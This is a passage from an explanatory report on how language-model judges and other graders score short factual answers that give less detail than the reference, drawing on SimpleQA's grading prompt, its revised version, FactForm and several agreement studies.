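Neither of the two examples for less detail tests a coarser answer, because "Alexander Fleming" identifies the same man as the longer reference and *The Late Show* is a different programme from *The Late Late Show*. The closest case is "Europe" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where the reference again sets the required level of detail.

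Another approach is to state the required level of detail in the question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark whose questions each have a single, indisputable answer. The questions often specify the level of detail, as in "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?", so a reply of "1896" is clearly incomplete.

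When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned SimpleQA to make *SimpleQA Verified*, they found questions asking for a month and year, or for a full date, whose reference answers were too specific or not specific enough. They corrected these answers from the sources. GRANOLA QA, from earlier work led by Yona, deals with the same problem by listing answers at several levels of detail.

Answers to precise questions are easier to mark, but many of the questions people type into a search engine leave the level of detail open, so a grader has to decide whether to accept a coarser answer.

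### Why researchers use LLM judges

An LLM judge has three advantages over a similarity metric for deciding whether to accept a coarser answer. It takes the question as input, which the standard similarity metrics don't. It is more likely to have learned that Westcliff-on-Sea is in England. Researchers can also specify in plain language how much detail it should require, whereas changing how a similarity metric scores answers means retraining or replacing it.

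Language-model judges are also cheap enough for routine use. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer, or $8 per 10,000 answers, for a judge that is given the reference answers.

Two studies from late 2026 show common ways of using language-model judges. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks answers to search questions by exact match, then has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judge those that fail. A coarser answer never matches the reference exactly, so the judge decides every such case, and the result depends on its instructions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) has judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each mark every short answer and takes the majority verdict. During development, the researchers found references that were missing correct answers after noticing that many models kept giving the same valid synonym.

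A majority vote among three judges reduces random errors, since the judges rarely misjudge the same answer by chance, but it can't remove an error that all three share. Feng and colleagues make this point about averaging a judge's scores over several runs, which leaves any systematic bias unchanged. If the instructions lead every judge to reject coarser answers, the panel will reject them too.

### The grading instructions of SimpleQA

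Many of these instructions come from SimpleQA's grading prompt, in which the judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains all the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference, and not attempted if it lacks the important information but contradicts nothing in the reference.

The prompt also has rules about detail, several of which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces. A numerical answer must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference contains more than the question asks for, the answer needs only what the question requires. In the prompt's example, the question asks which city OpenAI has its headquarters in and the reference is "San Francisco, California", so "San Francisco" is enough.

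These examples from the revised prompt of Haas and colleagues show where the boundaries lie:

| Question | Reference | Candidate | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of Barack Obama's children | Malia and Sasha | Malia. | incorrect |
| Names of Barack Obama's children | Malia and Sasha | he has two children, and one is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | not attempted |
| Number of citations of a paper | 120k (range 118k–122k) | 119k | correct |
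| Number of citations of a paper | 120k (range 118k–122k) | 100k | incorrect |
| Number of citations of a paper | 120k (range 118k–122k) | around 100k | not attempted |

None of the prompt's examples has a coarser place name, so a judge must grade "England" from the rules. "England" lacks the important information in "Westcliff-on-Sea" and contradicts nothing, so under the rules it is "not attempted". But the prompt lists the partial answer "Malia." as incorrect, even though it also contradicts nothing, unless naming one child implies that there are no others. A judge that applies the "Malia." example to all incomplete answers would mark "England" as incorrect too.

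The choice affects a system's score. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among attempted ones. With $C$ correct answers, $A$ attempted questions and $N$ questions in total, this simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A}.$$

Take again the system with 50 matching answers, 5 coarser ones and 45 wrong ones, and the more cautious system with 45, 20 and 35:

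| Grade for coarser answers | First system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| Not attempted | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Incorrect | 50.0 | 45.0 |

Accepting coarser answers would reverse the order of the systems, while marking them as not attempted almost closes the gap but leaves the order unchanged. The AA-Omniscience index puts the cautious system ahead even without giving credit for coarser answers, because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The same verdict from a judge can therefore lead to different rankings on different benchmarks.

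To revise the judge's prompt, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each answer ten times at a setting that makes its output highly random, then read the answers whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, with the reference "7". The model replied that the show gives no exact number but makes clear that he had been there for a very long time. The judge was inconsistent about whether this counted as an attempt. The random setting exaggerates how often a judge's grades would vary in normal use, but it does identify difficult cases, including vague answers.

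For numbers, the researchers replaced the rule about the last significant figure with a range written into each reference answer. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is still "8,282", but it now includes a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so "8,333", which the old prompt marked incorrect, passes. Small counts still need an exact match, while medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

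The ranges allow for small errors but not for less detail. In this example, the correct figure is 8,282, and the wrong answer 8,333 passes because it is close. Rounding 8,282 to the nearest thousand gives 8,000, which is outside the range, so "8,000" is graded incorrect and "around 8,000" would presumably count as not attempted.

### Later versions of the prompt

Other researchers have rewritten the SimpleQA prompt in ways that change how it treats incomplete answers. *Cortex* (2026) counts incomplete answers as incorrect and uses "not attempted" for answers too vague to make a factual claim. This wording suggests that "England" should be graded "incorrect", because it is incomplete but makes a factual claim. But *Cortex* also describes the "not attempted" grade as including insufficiently specific answers, which suggests that "England" should get that grade instead.

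*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of SimpleQA's grading rules, which keeps the examples about Obama's children but drops the notes on numbers and detail. Three judges that used it on GPT-4o mini's answers agreed with one another 89.4% of the time on average. Some of the questions came from SimpleQA, and others from Natural Questions, a set of searches that people typed, often without specifying the level of detail. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* likewise applies SimpleQA's rules to NQ-open, which is drawn from the same searches. The rules assume that each question has one indisputable answer, which is less often true of these searches.

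Judges also have trouble telling "incorrect" answers from "not attempted" ones. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the benchmark, the judge too often marked wrong answers as not attempted. On one model's answers, it agreed with human experts about this distinction only 75.27% of the time. Agreement rose to 97.58% after the researchers added three examples of answers that it should mark as incorrect. The improvement shows that a few added examples can change the grades of many answers near this boundary, where coarser answers also fall, but not that the judge handles coarser answers well, because the new examples target invented facts and failed outputs.

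### How judges treat underspecified answers

Several recent studies compare language-model judges with people, but none reports a judge's accuracy on coarser answers alone. Feng and colleagues provide the closest test. Their annotators looked up the facts behind 384 answers and marked an answer correct if it answered the question without a material factual error. The researchers then compared these labels with the scores of several graders, including LLM judges that ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and were given the question and the references.

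| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average credit lost on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| PEDANTS | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A perfect grader would have 0 in both columns. The LLM judges rarely accept a wrong answer, but the yes-or-no judge rejects about a fifth of the correct ones. BEM and PEDANTS reject slightly fewer correct answers but accept far more wrong ones.

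Judges wrongly reject answers mostly because the references are incomplete. In earlier tests on 624 answers, a yes-or-no judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A reference list can be incomplete because it lacks a coarser version of the answer, but also because it lacks an alternative answer or contains an outdated one. The one-in-five figure therefore doesn't show how often a judge rejects an answer for lack of detail.

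The annotators had marked as correct most of the answers that received the judges' least stable verdicts, which included "coarser", "partial" and "cannot judge". This is some of the best evidence that people accept coarser answers when they check the facts instead of comparing two texts. The evidence is indirect, because the judges applied these labels inconsistently and these answers include more than coarser ones.

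They built their own grader, FactForm, in response to these findings. A language model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and turns the results into a short note. The judge then fills in a form about the answer, and a program converts the form into a score. An answer that matches a reference scores 1. Any other answer scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, a coarser answer scores 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. A false statement about what was asked cuts the score to a quarter of its value, and the judge's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

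Suppose the note gives Fiona Lewis's birthplace as Westcliff-on-Sea in England. "England" would then get the same score as the town, and "Brighton" would get almost zero. If the note didn't give her birthplace and the judge estimated a 90% chance that "England" was correct, "England" would score 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.855. FactForm measures whether an answer is true and gives almost no weight to how informative it is. Its average error over correct and wrong answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of the other graders.

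The value of 0.85 was chosen by hand. Feng and colleagues tried 729 other tables of scores, and the error stayed between 0.073 and 0.081, so the human labels hardly determine how much credit a coarser answer should get. FactForm also has no advantage when the references are complete. On answers that the original labels already marked correct, the plain yes-or-no judge made fewer errors.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports similar strictness on questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o judged whether its own answers were factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the National Fire Agency's official reply. Two of the researchers marked the same answers, with a kappa of 0.88.

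| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the judge rejected 15% of those. Chae and colleagues give two different explanations. They suggest that the judge rejects answers that are consistent with the facts but underspecified. But when they examined the disagreements more closely, they found that most occurred when the official reply was short and the model's answer was more specific. In their example, someone asked whether some parts of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and referred the person to the fire station. The model listed all the exemptions in the standard. The human markers accepted the model's answer, but the judge rejected it.

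The closer reading is the stronger evidence because the researchers show the text of the case. It also points to the opposite problem, since Chae and colleagues describe generic replies that lacked a necessary name among the rare answers that the judge accepted and people rejected. For a question about inspections on military bases, the official reply directed the person to the Ministry of National Defense, while the model recommended asking the fire authorities, which people marked as too imprecise. The 10.8% is therefore weak support for the claim that judges reject coarser answers, and the fire-safety replies are also much longer than a place name.

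Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, explicitly instructed their judge to allow a more general answer if it still answers the question accurately and doesn't change the core fact. A separate rule, "Correct Vagueness", allows answers that are right but vague. In one example of this rule, the question asks what a shape must divide into to be symmetric, the reference is "Two or more identical pieces", and "two halves" passes. This is a poor example because "two halves" is narrower than the reference, not vaguer.

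According to the same instructions, the judge should be strict when a question expects a specific answer, as scientific and historical questions often do. The question about Fiona Lewis's birthplace could fall under either rule. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of 250 short answers and 94.8% of 250 facts within longer answers. These overall rates show little about how the judge applies the vagueness rule, because the 20 disagreements on short answers could include most of the coarser answers or none of them.

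In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested models on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. They found that a language-model judge given a whole list at once tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible, and so overlooks missing or invented ones. Their software therefore splits the model's list and the reference list into items and pairs them by shared wording, and the judge marks each pair separately. For example, one question asks which of the songs nominated for an award Bruno Mars both performed and choreographed, and it has three correct answers. A model that names only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8.

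Marking each item separately gives partial answers partial credit without asking the judge how much an omission matters. It doesn't do the same for coarser answers, because the judge must still mark each item as correct or incorrect. If a question asks for the dates of three events and a model gives only the years, the judge must decide three times whether an answer like "1961" is correct when the reference is "August 4, 1961".
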